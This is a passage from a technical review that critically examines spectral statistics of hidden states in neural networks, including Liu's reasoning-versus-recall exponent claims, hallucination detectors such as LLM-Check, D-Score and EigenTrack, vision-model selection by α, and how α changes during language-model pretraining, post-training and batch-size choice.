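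0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.19

If all the models get the same prompt, the shared shift cancels and the ICC rises to 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.80. This is a good reason to use the same texts for every model, as Liu and colleagues do, though it helps less if some prompts raise one model's exponent and lower another's. Even when exponents rank models well within one study, they can be unsafe to compare with values from a study that used different texts.

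Resampling gives error bars without a formula. From ten prompts, we draw ten at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each prompt we draw, and recompute the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. Dahlem and colleagues used about 7,200 measurements from up to 50 texts per model to estimate the share of attention heads with conductance below a threshold. The margin was about 0.6 percentage points when they treated the measurements as independent, but up to 4 points when they resampled whole texts. About 160 independent measurements would give that wider margin.

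Resampling prompts with replacement tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are only ten prompts. Each resample also repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct texts in a large collection. For a pooled spectrum, this adds the same kind of bias as using a smaller sample. The resampled exponents can therefore centre on the wrong value, which makes their spread more useful than their average.

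The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Resampling questions is right for a claim about questions like those in HaluEval, but a claim that a score detects errors in general requires resampling benchmarks. A study with three benchmarks then has a sample size of three, even if one contains 10,000 questions.

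## Can the spectrum of one answer reveal reasoning or error?

Several groups compute a spectrum from the hidden states of a single text and use it to judge whether the model was reasoning or recalling a fact, and whether its answer is right. Liu makes the strongest claims, including that an exponent perfectly separated right from wrong answers in one model. On new kinds of problem, that exponent did little or no better than chance, and the tables behind several of the other findings contradict one another. Papers on detectors that use other spectral statistics make weaker claims, and some of those detectors still show a modest signal after controls for length.

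### Reasoning and recall in 11 models

Liu tested 11 open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 21 tasks. Thirteen tasks required reasoning, such as chains of arithmetic, syllogisms and tracing a loop in a program. Six required a fact, such as a capital city or the date of an event, and two used random tokens or shuffled words. At each layer he fitted a power law to all the singular values of one text's hidden states, so the exponents below are half the corresponding eigenvalue exponents. His main formula leaves out centring, but his appendix lists it as a step. He fitted the power law to whole texts, and to the prompt and response separately.

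Liu claims that α is lower for reasoning than for recall, which would mean that reasoning spreads variance over more directions. He also claims that instruction tuning, which trains a raw "base" model to follow requests, reverses the difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, the reasoning exponent was 0.318 below the recall exponent, while in the instruction-tuned version it was 0.121 above. Liu interprets this to mean that base models reason with broad representations and tuned models with focused, efficient ones.

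α was significantly lower for reasoning in seven of the 11 models, not nine as his abstract states. The other two models with a significant difference, both tuned Qwen models, had higher α for reasoning.

The significance levels are also hard to believe. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liu reports p < 10^(-65). If each task contributed one text, a t-test comparing 13 reasoning texts with 6 factual ones would need a t-statistic above 10,000 to reach that level. The test probably treated the measurements from each layer as independent observations, although all the layers process the same tokens for a given text.

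### Means that don't match the stated differences

A bigger problem is that the differences stated in Liu's tables don't all match the means. His main table and an appendix table each list the mean exponent for reasoning, the mean exponent for recall, and the difference between them. The table below compares the stated differences with those calculated from the means. It also includes the prompt-to-response shift, which is the mean exponent of responses minus that of prompts.

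| Model | Stated difference (reasoning − recall) | Implied by main table | Prompt-to-response shift | Implied by appendix | Stated difference, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.219 | −0.322 | −0.321 | −0.322 | +0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.318 | −0.413 | −0.413 | −0.318 | +0.301 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.464 | −0.680 | −0.680 | −0.464 | +0.221 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.206 | −0.739 | −0.739 | −0.473 | +0.307 |
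| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +0.121 | −0.460 | −0.459 | −0.460 | +0.291 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | −0.291 | +0.013 | +0.013 | −0.251 | −0.318 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.096 | +0.489 | +0.489 | −0.096 | −0.118 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.130 | +0.367 | +0.367 | −0.130 | −0.163 |
| Phi-2 | −0.106 | −0.180 | −0.179 | −0.180 | −0.124 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +0.009 | −0.599 | −0.599 | −0.599 | +0.019 |
| TinyLlama-Chat | −0.119 | +0.346 | +0.346 | +0.346 | −0.059 |

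In all 11 rows of the main table, the means in the "reasoning" and "recall" columns differ by the prompt-to-response shift, to within 0.001. For Qwen2.5-3B, the means are 0.985 and 1.398, a difference of −0.413, not the stated −0.318. The columns most likely contain the means for responses and prompts, respectively.

The appendix gives means that match the stated difference for four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and the two Pythia models). Five rows repeat the figures from the main table. The last two, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, match neither the stated difference nor the main table.

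This matters most for the claimed reversal. In the appendix, the mean for reasoning is lower than the mean for recall in both tuned Qwen models, although the stated differences are positive. The Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct row only repeats what appear to be the prompt and response means, so it is not evidence for or against the reversal. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the means are 1.114 for reasoning and 1.587 for recall, a gap of −0.473, which is slightly larger in magnitude than any base model's.

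Another of Liu's results suggests where the −0.473 comes from. He fits a line to the reasoning–recall gap against the logarithm of model size for four Qwen base models, although he lists only three, and reports a slope of −0.074, an intercept of −0.317 and an R² of 0.46. Adding a fourth point to the three listed models, at 1.5 billion parameters and a gap of −0.473, gives the same slope, an intercept of −0.318 and an R² of 0.45. So the row for the tuned 1.5B model probably holds results from the base model of that size, or else the trend for base models includes a tuned one. If the row holds base-model results, no means in the paper support the reversal. If the trend includes a tuned model, some means contradict it. The trend is also weak, since four unrelated points would fit a line this well about a third of the time.

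The reversal is absent when only the responses are analyzed. In all five Qwen models, both base and tuned, α was 0.22 to 0.31 higher for reasoning than for recall. For the base models, the claimed effect of reasoning therefore depends on including the prompt, which the model didn't write. Liu notes the change of sign and attributes it to the large shift between prompt and response. In the other six models, the difference had the same sign as for whole texts and was negative in five. Reasoning responses may well have distinctive spectra, but whether their α is higher or lower than for recall seems to depend on the model family.

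Liu's second comparison for the reversal, Phi-2 against Phi-3.5-mini, doesn't isolate the effect of tuning because the two models also differ in size and design. The tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed no significant difference.

He also sorts the models by whether α rises or falls from prompt to response, and attributes the difference mainly to normalisation, the step that rescales hidden states inside each layer. He says that α rises in models that use LayerNorm, an older method, and falls or stays the same in models that use RMSNorm, a newer one. By his own inventory, two of the 11 models are exceptions, since α rises in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, and falls in Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm.

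### Short prompts and ten-token windows

If the prompt drives part of the result, its length matters. Liu gives token counts for five prompts that he used to track α through the response. The three reasoning prompts had 46, 50 and 71 tokens, and the two factual ones had 7 and 10.

After centring, a seven-token prompt has at most six nonzero singular values, and the seventh is zero apart from rounding error. Suppose the nonzero values follow 1/k exactly and rounding leaves the last value at 0.001. Fitting every rank, as Liu's formula specifies, then gives α = 2.28 for seven tokens and 1.07 for 50, although the correct answer is 1 for both. This error would make recall look steeper than reasoning, as he reports for most models. It is unclear how much it affected his results. His fits have an R² of at least 0.71, compared with only 0.47 in the seven-token example, so his code may drop the zero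 value. Even so, six points are very few for fitting a power law.

The token-level findings come from the same five texts, all run through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each generated token, Liu recomputed α from the last ten tokens. Ten rows give ten singular values. If he centred the windows as he did the full texts, one of those values is zero except for rounding error, which can then change α substantially. For example, if the first nine values follow 1/k, α is 1.75 when rounding leaves the tenth at 0.001 and 2.89 when it leaves it at 0.000001. Liu acknowledges that ten-point fits are noisy and smooths the curves for plotting, but not for the statistics.

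He found that changes in α from token to token were correlated between layers, from 0.86 between layers 9 and 18 to 0.18 between layers 0 and 35. He describes this as an exponential decay with a characteristic length of about 20 layers. However, three pairs of layers that are nine apart had correlations ranging from 0.44 to 0.86, so distance is only part of the explanation. Some correlation is also inevitable, because at each step the window gains the same token and loses the same token at every layer.

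Reasoning texts had lower correlations than factual ones, which Liu takes as a sign that reasoning needs more independent processing in distant layers. The correlation between the first and last layers was 0.19 lower for reasoning texts, but so was the correlation between layers 27 and 35, which are only eight apart. It's hard to attribute either difference to reasoning, because there were only three texts in one group and two in the other, and the prompt lengths were very different.

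Liu also reports that α changes sharply at paragraph breaks, at headings such as "Step 2:" and at words such as "therefore". He likens these changes to phase transitions between steps of thought. He gives examples but doesn't measure whether sharp changes fall on such tokens more often than chance. A paragraph break may change a spectrum computed from ten rows whatever the text is about. Testing recipes or lists of facts laid out in numbered steps would help show whether formatting alone causes the changes.

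### Perfect prediction, then chance

To test the claim about correctness, Liu had six models attempt 200 maths and logic problems each. He trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from α whether each answer was right. He split the problems into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. He computed α for four groups of layers and reported the group that worked best for each model.

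| Model | Problems answered correctly | Best AUROC, group of layers | Best AUROC, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 1.000 | 0.999 (layer 23) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 0.995 | 0.978 (layer 20) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36% | 0.945 | 0.808 (layer 30) |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29% | 0.947 | 0.761 (layer 0) |
| Phi-2 | 27% | 0.974 | 0.960 (layer 26) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0% | 0.500 | 0.5 |

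Liu's average AUROC of 0.893 over six models understates his result because he entered 0.5 for Pythia-2.8B, which got every problem wrong and so has no AUROC. The average of the other five is 0.972.

Liu then tried 40 problems of four new kinds: tracing Python code, everyday arithmetic and dates, multi-step word problems, and logic puzzles solved by elimination. The AUROC was 0.600 for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 20 of the 40 correctly, and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 18. With so few problems, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither result differs clearly from chance (0.5). Liu says that the test "partially limits" his claim. This seems too mild, since a detector that works only on familiar kinds of problem may not be detecting errors.

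α may reflect the kind of problem rather than whether the answer is correct. On the new set, Qwen2.5-7B answered 8 of 10 code problems correctly, 6 of 10 logic puzzles, 4 of 10 everyday problems and 2 of 10 word problems. A classifier that scored each answer only by the success rate for its kind of problem would have an AUROC of 0.75, well above the 0.600 of α. The original 200 problems also included different kinds, and a random split puts the same kinds into both the training and test data.

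In Qwen2.5-7B, α at layer 0 already predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.937, and in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, layer 0 predicted correctness better than any other single layer. The model has done little or no processing at layer 0, so the spectrum there mostly reflects which tokens the text contains and how many. These results are what we would expect if α reflected length, wording or problem type, and they are hard to reconcile with Liu's view that correctness shows in deep layers because the model is reasoning successfully there.

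Unfinished answers could also have contributed, because Liu capped responses at 200 tokens. A response that hit the cap before reaching its result would count as wrong and have the maximum length, so α might separate finished answers from unfinished ones. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B would be especially likely to run out of tokens, because its developers trained it to write long chains of reasoning. This explanation is untested, because Liu reports neither the lengths of right and wrong responses nor the AUROC of length alone. It may not apply to base models, which often keep writing after they have answered, because their right answers would then reach the cap too.

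It is also unclear whether wrong answers should have higher or lower α than right ones, which anyone using α as a monitor would need to know. Liu explains the result by saying that successful reasoning has low α and that failing models fall back to high α. But on the new problems, Qwen2.5-7B's right answers had a higher mean α at a late layer than its wrong answers (0.728 against 0.684), and Liu describes this as the same direction as in the original test.

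The claim that α predicts correctness before the final answer is also doubtful. The "early", "mid" and "late" phases in the experiment are groups of layers, not stages of the response, and Liu does not describe removing the answer's tokens before fitting α.

### Detectors that use other spectral statistics

Three detectors use the spectrum of one text without fitting a power law. The simplest is LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024. It needs no training and only one pass through the model. It scores hidden states by the average logarithm of their covariance eigenvalues, and scores attention and output probabilities separately.

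The hidden-state score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, so it does not measure slope. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give the same score as eigenvalues of 2 and 2, although the first pair falls steeply and the second is flat. Unlike α, the score also depends on overall scale. Doubling every hidden state multiplies each eigenvalue by four and adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score. Dahlem and colleagues note that the score can flag an unreliable answer but can't identify the type of failure.

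D-Score is closer to an exponent. Raimondi and colleagues define it as the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, for a chosen τ. If the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(-a) and the text has enough tokens, the score is τ^(1/a), rounded down, so a flatter spectrum scores higher. With τ = 10, the score is 10 for a = 1 and 100 for a = 0.5. Raimondi and colleagues do not centre the matrix, so a large mean can raise the largest singular value and lower the score. With τ = 10 and a = 1, tripling the first singular value lowers the score from 10 to 3.

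D-Score is based on the idea that a text which conflicts with knowledge encoded in the model should activate extra directions that represent doubt or counter-evidence. Raimondi and colleagues prove that if the conflict adds q strong enough directions, all perpendicular to the existing ones, the count rises by at least q. The proof assumes that these directions are added, and only experiments can show whether false statements add them.

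They tested D-Score on two collections of model-written text with annotated errors: FAVA-Annotation, which covers factual mistakes, and the summarisation part of RAGTruth, which covers statements that the source documents don't support. The AUROCs were:

| Model | FAVA, LLM-Check | FAVA, D-Score | RAGTruth, LLM-Check | RAGTruth, D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
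| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

D-Score beat LLM-Check's hidden-state score in every comparison, but the margins probably overstate its advantage because Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model. They say a working detector should choose its layer on separate data. They report no results by length, and they expect D-Score to miss any error that the model doesn't represent internally as an error.

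To check that last point, they asked each model whether the texts contained a hallucination, and kept only the false texts that the model flagged. If D-Score detects errors that the model recognises, its AUROC should rise. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on a subset of 118 texts. It rose only from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna-7B and stayed at about 0.63 for Llama-2-7B, so the support for their explanation comes mostly from Llama-3-8B.

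*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) follows the spectrum as the model generates an answer. For each token, it joins the hidden states from several layers into one vector, and it keeps the most recent vectors in a sliding window. From each window it computes 22 features, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy of the spectrum and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one window to the next, learns from labelled examples to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones.

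They expect hallucination to weaken the structure in the hidden states and bring the spectrum closer to that of noise. But for windows this short, the noise spectrum is far flatter than the spectra of real text. With 50 tokens and a single layer of 4,096 dimensions, independent noise of variance 1 would give nonzero eigenvalues between about 65 and 101, so the largest would be only about 1.6 times the smallest. Joining several layers flattens the noise spectrum further. The distance from noise therefore probably mainly measures how unequal the eigenvalues are.

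Ettori and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.94 for seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of which also processes images. On LLaMa-7B, the AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best of the four earlier detectors they tested. With only three features instead of 22, it ranged from 0.698 to 0.789, depending on which three they used.

The labels make these numbers hard to interpret. For each passage in a question-answering dataset, the model answered either the passage's own question or an unrelated one written by another model. Ettori and colleagues labelled the first kind of answer factual and the second hallucinated, and used a further language model to check the answers. The two classes therefore differ in their prompts as well as their truth. A classifier could score well by detecting the mismatch between question and passage, which exists before the model makes any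 mistake. The AUROC rose steeply within the first few tokens of the answer, which Ettori's group reads as early detection of hallucination, but detecting mismatched questions would produce the same rise.

Ettori and colleagues found that windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. They leave theoretical guarantees and the automatic choice of features, windows and layers to future work. They report no control for answer length.

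In both D-Score and EigenTrack, hallucinated text has a flatter, more dispersed spectrum, whereas in Liu's explanation dispersion indicates a correct answer. The tasks might account for this difference, since Liu studied maths and logic while the others studied factual claims. It could also arise if all of these methods partly measure length, because the relation between length and error varies between datasets.

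### Effective rank under better labels

How well a detector appears to perform depends on how answers are labelled right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress*, the 2025 re-evaluation that found effective rank to be little better than token count, first checked the labels. Three people judged 200 answers from Mistral-7B, chosen to include many on which two automatic labelling methods disagreed. The agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge and 0.14 for ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Because the sample overrepresents difficult cases, both methods would probably agree with people more often on ordinary answers.

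*The Illusion of Progress* then gives the AUROC of effective rank under both kinds of label, and again after adding five worked examples to each prompt:

| Model and dataset | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels | Judge's labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 0.754 | 0.621 | 0.681 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.638 |
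| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.518 | 0.511 | 0.690 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.851 | 0.645 | 0.703 |

The better labels lowered the AUROC in every row, by anywhere from 0.007 to 0.247. Effective rank was unstable even with those labels. For Mistral on SQuAD, it was no better than guessing when the prompts had no examples, but its AUROC reached 0.690 when they did.

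LLM-Check's hidden-state score did worse in the same tests. With the judge's labels and no examples, it averaged 0.520 for Llama and 0.544 for Mistral. Its correlation with answer length was fairly weak, at −0.19 and 0.31, so it reflected neither length nor error very well in these tests. Semantic entropy, a non-spectral method that measures how much meaning varies across ten answers to the same question, averaged 0.760 and 0.712. It requires ten generations instead of one.

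### What survives the controls

Dahlem and colleagues provide the only length-controlled results for these detectors. They tested LLM-Check and a simplified EigenTrack on GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5. The simplified EigenTrack uses a linear classifier instead of the recurrent network. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and includes LLM-Check's score for output uncertainty for comparison.

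| Benchmark | LLM-Check, hidden states | EigenTrack, simplified | LLM-Check, output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.70–0.72 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.68–0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.59–0.63 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.52–0.58 |
| MedHallu | 0.60–0.72 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.58–0.64 |

The hidden-state score contains some information about errors beyond what length provides. On two of the benchmarks, it did slightly better than output uncertainty, which can be measured without access to hidden states. But the margins of error are wide. For GPT-2 on HaluEval, the hidden-state score's 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.81.

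These figures are also well above the 0.52 and 0.54 that the same score averaged in *The Illusion of Progress*. Several differences in setup might explain the gap. The models in the length-controlled tests were much smaller, and they read answers supplied by the benchmark instead of writing their own. Dahlem and colleagues also chose each score's direction from the labels, which raises weak results slightly.

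The EigenTrack result is weaker evidence against the original method. The linear classifier can't follow changes over time as a recurrent network can, and half the answers in HaluEval have seven tokens or fewer, while Ettori and colleagues recommend a window of 25 to 50. A fair test would apply the full method to longer answers, comparing true and false answers of matched length to the same questions.

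An AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 has limited practical use. D-Score's best result was 0.670, for Llama-3-8B on FAVA. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of correct texts, it caught 18% of the false ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 answers were false, it would catch about 36 of them, miss the other 164, and wrongly flag about 40 correct answers. Such a score might still be worth combining with other signals, since it takes little compute.

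The evidence for the exponent itself is weaker. In most of the models Liu tested, α differs between reasoning and recall responses, but the sign of the difference depends on the model family, and he did not control for response length. His method of predicting correctness from α has been tested once on unfamiliar problems, and α ranked the answers less well than problem type alone would have.

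## Does the exponent track training and model quality?

α has worked fairly well for choosing between training runs of one model design but poorly for ranking models of different designs, though the poor results come from image networks. In language models, α falls and then rises during pretraining while accuracy keeps improving, so a high or low α alone doesn't indicate quality.

### The proposal that α near 1 is best

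Self-supervised learning trains an image network without labels. Researchers usually judge the result by freezing the network and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. This takes labelled images and some computing time. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) proposed judging the network by α instead.

They argued that α should be neither too high nor too low. A high α slows down gradient descent. A low α leaves more of the variance beyond a certain rank, which raises an upper bound on the error. In 1,000 dimensions, the share of variance beyond rank 100 is 70% for α = 0.5, 31% for α = 1 and 0.5% for α = 2. Both effects change smoothly with α, so neither identifies 1 as the best value. Their case for 1 relied on the 1/n spectrum of the mouse cortex, the theorem on benign overfitting, and experiments.

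The experiments used nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agrawal and colleagues took the output of several layers in each network, computed α, and trained a linear probe to recognise objects or indoor scenes. In the preprint of this work, Ghosh and colleagues give the correlations between α and accuracy on each side of 1:

| Task | Layers with α below 1 | Layers with α above 1 |
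|---|---|---|
| Objects (STL10) | 0.49 | −0.92 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT67) | 0.71 | −0.67 |

Accuracy therefore rose as α approached 1 from either side, although one family of networks, the ResNets, was an exception on scenes. (The running text of both papers prints −0.922 for both sides on objects. That would mean accuracy fell as α approached 1 from below, so the 0.49 in the preprint's figure caption is presumably the right number.)

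These correlations compare layers, not finished models. Deeper layers had higher accuracy, as expected in networks trained to recognise objects, and the deepest layers had α close to 1. Depth could therefore explain the whole pattern even if α had no connection to quality.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Agrawal and colleagues trained one network design, ResNet-50, many times with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that pushes features to be uncorrelated. They varied the strength of that push, the learning rate and the size of the network's final block. α showed which runs would classify images well, while the training loss did not. Computing α for ImageNet took 4 minutes, compared with 58 minutes for training a probe.

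The method needs some labels, because in the published selection procedure researchers train probes on some of the models and use the accuracies to find the best range of α. Agrawal and colleagues also call an α near 1 necessary but not sufficient for a good model. If we shuffle the feature vectors among the images, α stays the same but a probe can no longer learn the task.

In *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) adjusted trained networks' features so that the eigenvalues fell with a chosen exponent. This made the features more useful for new tasks and when labels were scarce, across several training methods and architectures. Because they changed the exponent directly, their result is better evidence than a correlation that the spectrum affects how well a simple classifier can use the features. It doesn't show that the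 exponent a network already has predicts how good the network is.

### A test on 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They collected 260 image networks, mostly from four architecture families, and computed α and several other label-free scores from each network's final layer. They checked how well each score predicted the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets of everyday objects, food, flowers, scenes and satellite images.

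Many of the models are closely related. For example, seven are versions of ResNet-18 with the same number of dimensions but different training recipes. Treating them as independent would make the results look too certain, so Arputharaj and colleagues grouped the models by architecture, number of dimensions and training objective, and resampled whole groups to calculate significance levels. They also corrected for the large number of tests.

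The correlation between α and accuracy was insignificant on almost all the datasets. The researchers concluded that α was unstable because it depends on the fit window, and they left it out of the rest of their analysis.

They also tested the claim that α near 1 is best. If it is, accuracy should rise with α among models with α below 1. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, accuracy fell significantly as α rose. An appendix gives the correlation between accuracy and the distance of α from 1 for five fit windows, which should be negative if the claim is right. Of the 25 correlations for datasets other than the satellite images, none is significantly negative and five are significantly positive. The satellite images are excluded because the published tables disagree about the sign of α's effect for them.

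Intrinsic dimension did best of the scores. It estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a point's position within the data, by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the data locally fill d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller has a median of 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.07 for d = 10. Intrinsic dimension can be low even when the spectrum is flat. For example, a curve that winds through 1,000 directions with equal variance in each has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

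The table gives rank correlations with accuracy for intrinsic dimension and effective rank. The last column gives the range over the four architecture families, each analysed separately.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, all models | Effective rank, all models | Effective rank, one architecture at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.75 |
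| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.80 |

Models with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on every dataset, though only slightly on scenes and satellite images. Even intrinsic dimension was an unreliable predictor of accuracy within some model families. Among ResNets, its relationship with accuracy was insignificant on four of the six datasets.

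Effective rank predicted accuracy much better within an architecture than across all the models. Mixing architectures can weaken or reverse a relationship that holds within each one. Suppose three models of one architecture have α values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and accuracies of 70%, 68% and 66%, while three models of a better architecture have α values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and accuracies of 80%, 78% and 76%. Within each architecture, accuracy falls as α rises, but the rank correlation over all six models is +0.54.

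The strong results for effective rank within an architecture may mostly reflect model size. Wider networks have more dimensions, so their effective rank can be higher, and they are usually more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of dimensions, only 1 of the 24 correlations within architectures was significantly positive, and 8 were significantly negative.

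The same problem would affect language models. When Jha and Reagen widened small LLaMA models, effective rank rose, but so did the number of parameters, so the higher effective rank partly reflects model size.

Arputharaj and colleagues dropped α before they analyzed the architectures separately, so they don't show whether it tracks model quality within one. The Barlow Twins experiment suggests that it can, at least for that method. Neither study included language models.

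### How α changes during pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked α and effective rank during the training of the Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). They used public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. At each checkpoint, they computed both measures from the last layer, using only the last token's vector from each web text.

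The training loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases:

| Phase | α | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Rises | Falls quickly | The learning rate increases, and the model's output is repetitive |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Falls | Grows two- to threefold | The model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases |
| "Compression-seeking" | Rises | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions improves sharply |

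The same value of α can therefore occur in different phases, and OLMo-2 7B seemed to start another round of expansion and compression late in training. So we can't tell from a single value how far training has progressed. Liu and colleagues saw a similar sequence in some of their small-batch training runs. They treat it as secondary evidence, because whether it was visible depended heavily on how they lined up the measurements.

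Li and colleagues connected the phases to what the Pythia models were learning. For each token of an answer, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, and estimated next-token probabilities from the tokens that followed it there. About 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long, so the probabilities mostly reflect short phrases. The match between these probabilities and the model's own rose while α was falling, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or dropped slightly.

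Accuracy did not follow α. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy improved both while α was falling and while it was rising. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, most of the improvement came while α was rising. A researcher who sampled only the middle of training would therefore associate higher SciQ accuracy with a lower α, but sampling only the later part would suggest the opposite.

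They also tested which directions the models need. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23%, about chance for four options. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 85%. This is a good reason to look beyond the largest eigenvalues. It shows that the other directions contain information the model needs, but it doesn't show that the slope of their eigenvalues measures how much of it they contain.

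To explain the phases, Li and colleagues studied a simple linear model trained to predict classes. It went through all three phases when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in language models, which have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in a hidden state. The linear model separated the common classes first, and its representations then expanded as its predictions for them became more confident. Later it separated the rare classes, but with no spare directions left, it reused the existing ones and put most of the new variance in the strongest. The compression phase disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions.

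This helps explain the phases, but it doesn't show that compression causes better answers. Li and colleagues say their findings are mainly correlational.

### What post-training does to the exponent

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues examined three stages of it in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3.1:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, raised effective rank.
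- Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised effective rank further and lowered α.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it gets a reward for answers that a program can check, lowered effective rank and raised α.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, shows why a higher α isn't simply better or worse. Li and colleagues gave the model many attempts at competition maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. The training made good answers more frequent but reduced the variety of solutions the model tried. Whether the rise in α accompanied an improvement therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets.

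A higher effective rank also had drawbacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on the same collection of conversations. The later checkpoints, which had a higher effective rank, fitted new conversations from that collection better but did no better or slightly worse on conversations from another source.

These results come from one sequence of post-training stages applied to one model. They show that α can move in either direction while developers improve a model, but they don't show that each method always moves it in the same direction.

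### Choosing a batch size from the early tail

Spectral Lens, the May 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, has the best evidence for a practical use of α in language models. The evidence concerns batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update. A model reaches the same loss with fewer tokens at some batch sizes than at others, but finding the best one normally means training a model with each.

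Liu and colleagues started from a small 12-layer GPT-2-style model and added improvements one at a time, which gave a series of designs. They trained each design with six batch sizes, from 1 to 32 sequences, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They counted the tokens each run needed to reach a validation loss of 3.2. They also trained 36- and 48-layer models, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters, using four batch sizes for each.

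Runs with a smaller α early in training, measured over a window in the tail of the final layer's spectrum, needed fewer tokens. Within a design, the rank correlation between early α and tokens needed averaged 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones.

Each correlation for the larger models is based on only four points, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Four points fall in perfect order by chance once in 24 tries, compared with once in 720 for six points. With four points, the highest possible correlation below 1 is 0.8, which occurs when two neighbours swap places. If the average of 0.95 covers the four larger models that Liu and colleagues list in their overview, then three of the models had their points in perfect order and the fourth had one swap.

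The four experiments aren't independent, because their designs build on one another and their models were trained on the same kind of data. The chance of four independent experiments doing that well, about 1 in 25,000, therefore doesn't apply to them. If batch size affects α and training efficiency in the same way in all four, each new design mostly repeats the same finding.

The choice of window and layer also matters. Liu and colleagues used higher ranks for larger models without an independent way to find where the tail begins, and in the 36-layer models only the last layer gave a strong positive correlation in all three designs. This much freedom makes it easy to find a perfect order by chance. If a researcher tried three windows at each of four layers, and the 12 results were independent, at least one would put four batch sizes in perfect order about 40% of the time. Using the last layer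 and a stated rule for the window reduces this risk, but the rule still needs to be tested on new models.

The correlation also depends on when in training it is measured. In the 12-layer models, it peaked after about 20% of training. In three designs it was strongly negative at first, so measuring too early would have led to choosing the wrong batch size. In three others it fell to about 0.5 after the peak. Liu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the changes in each design, but they came up with these explanations after seeing the curves.

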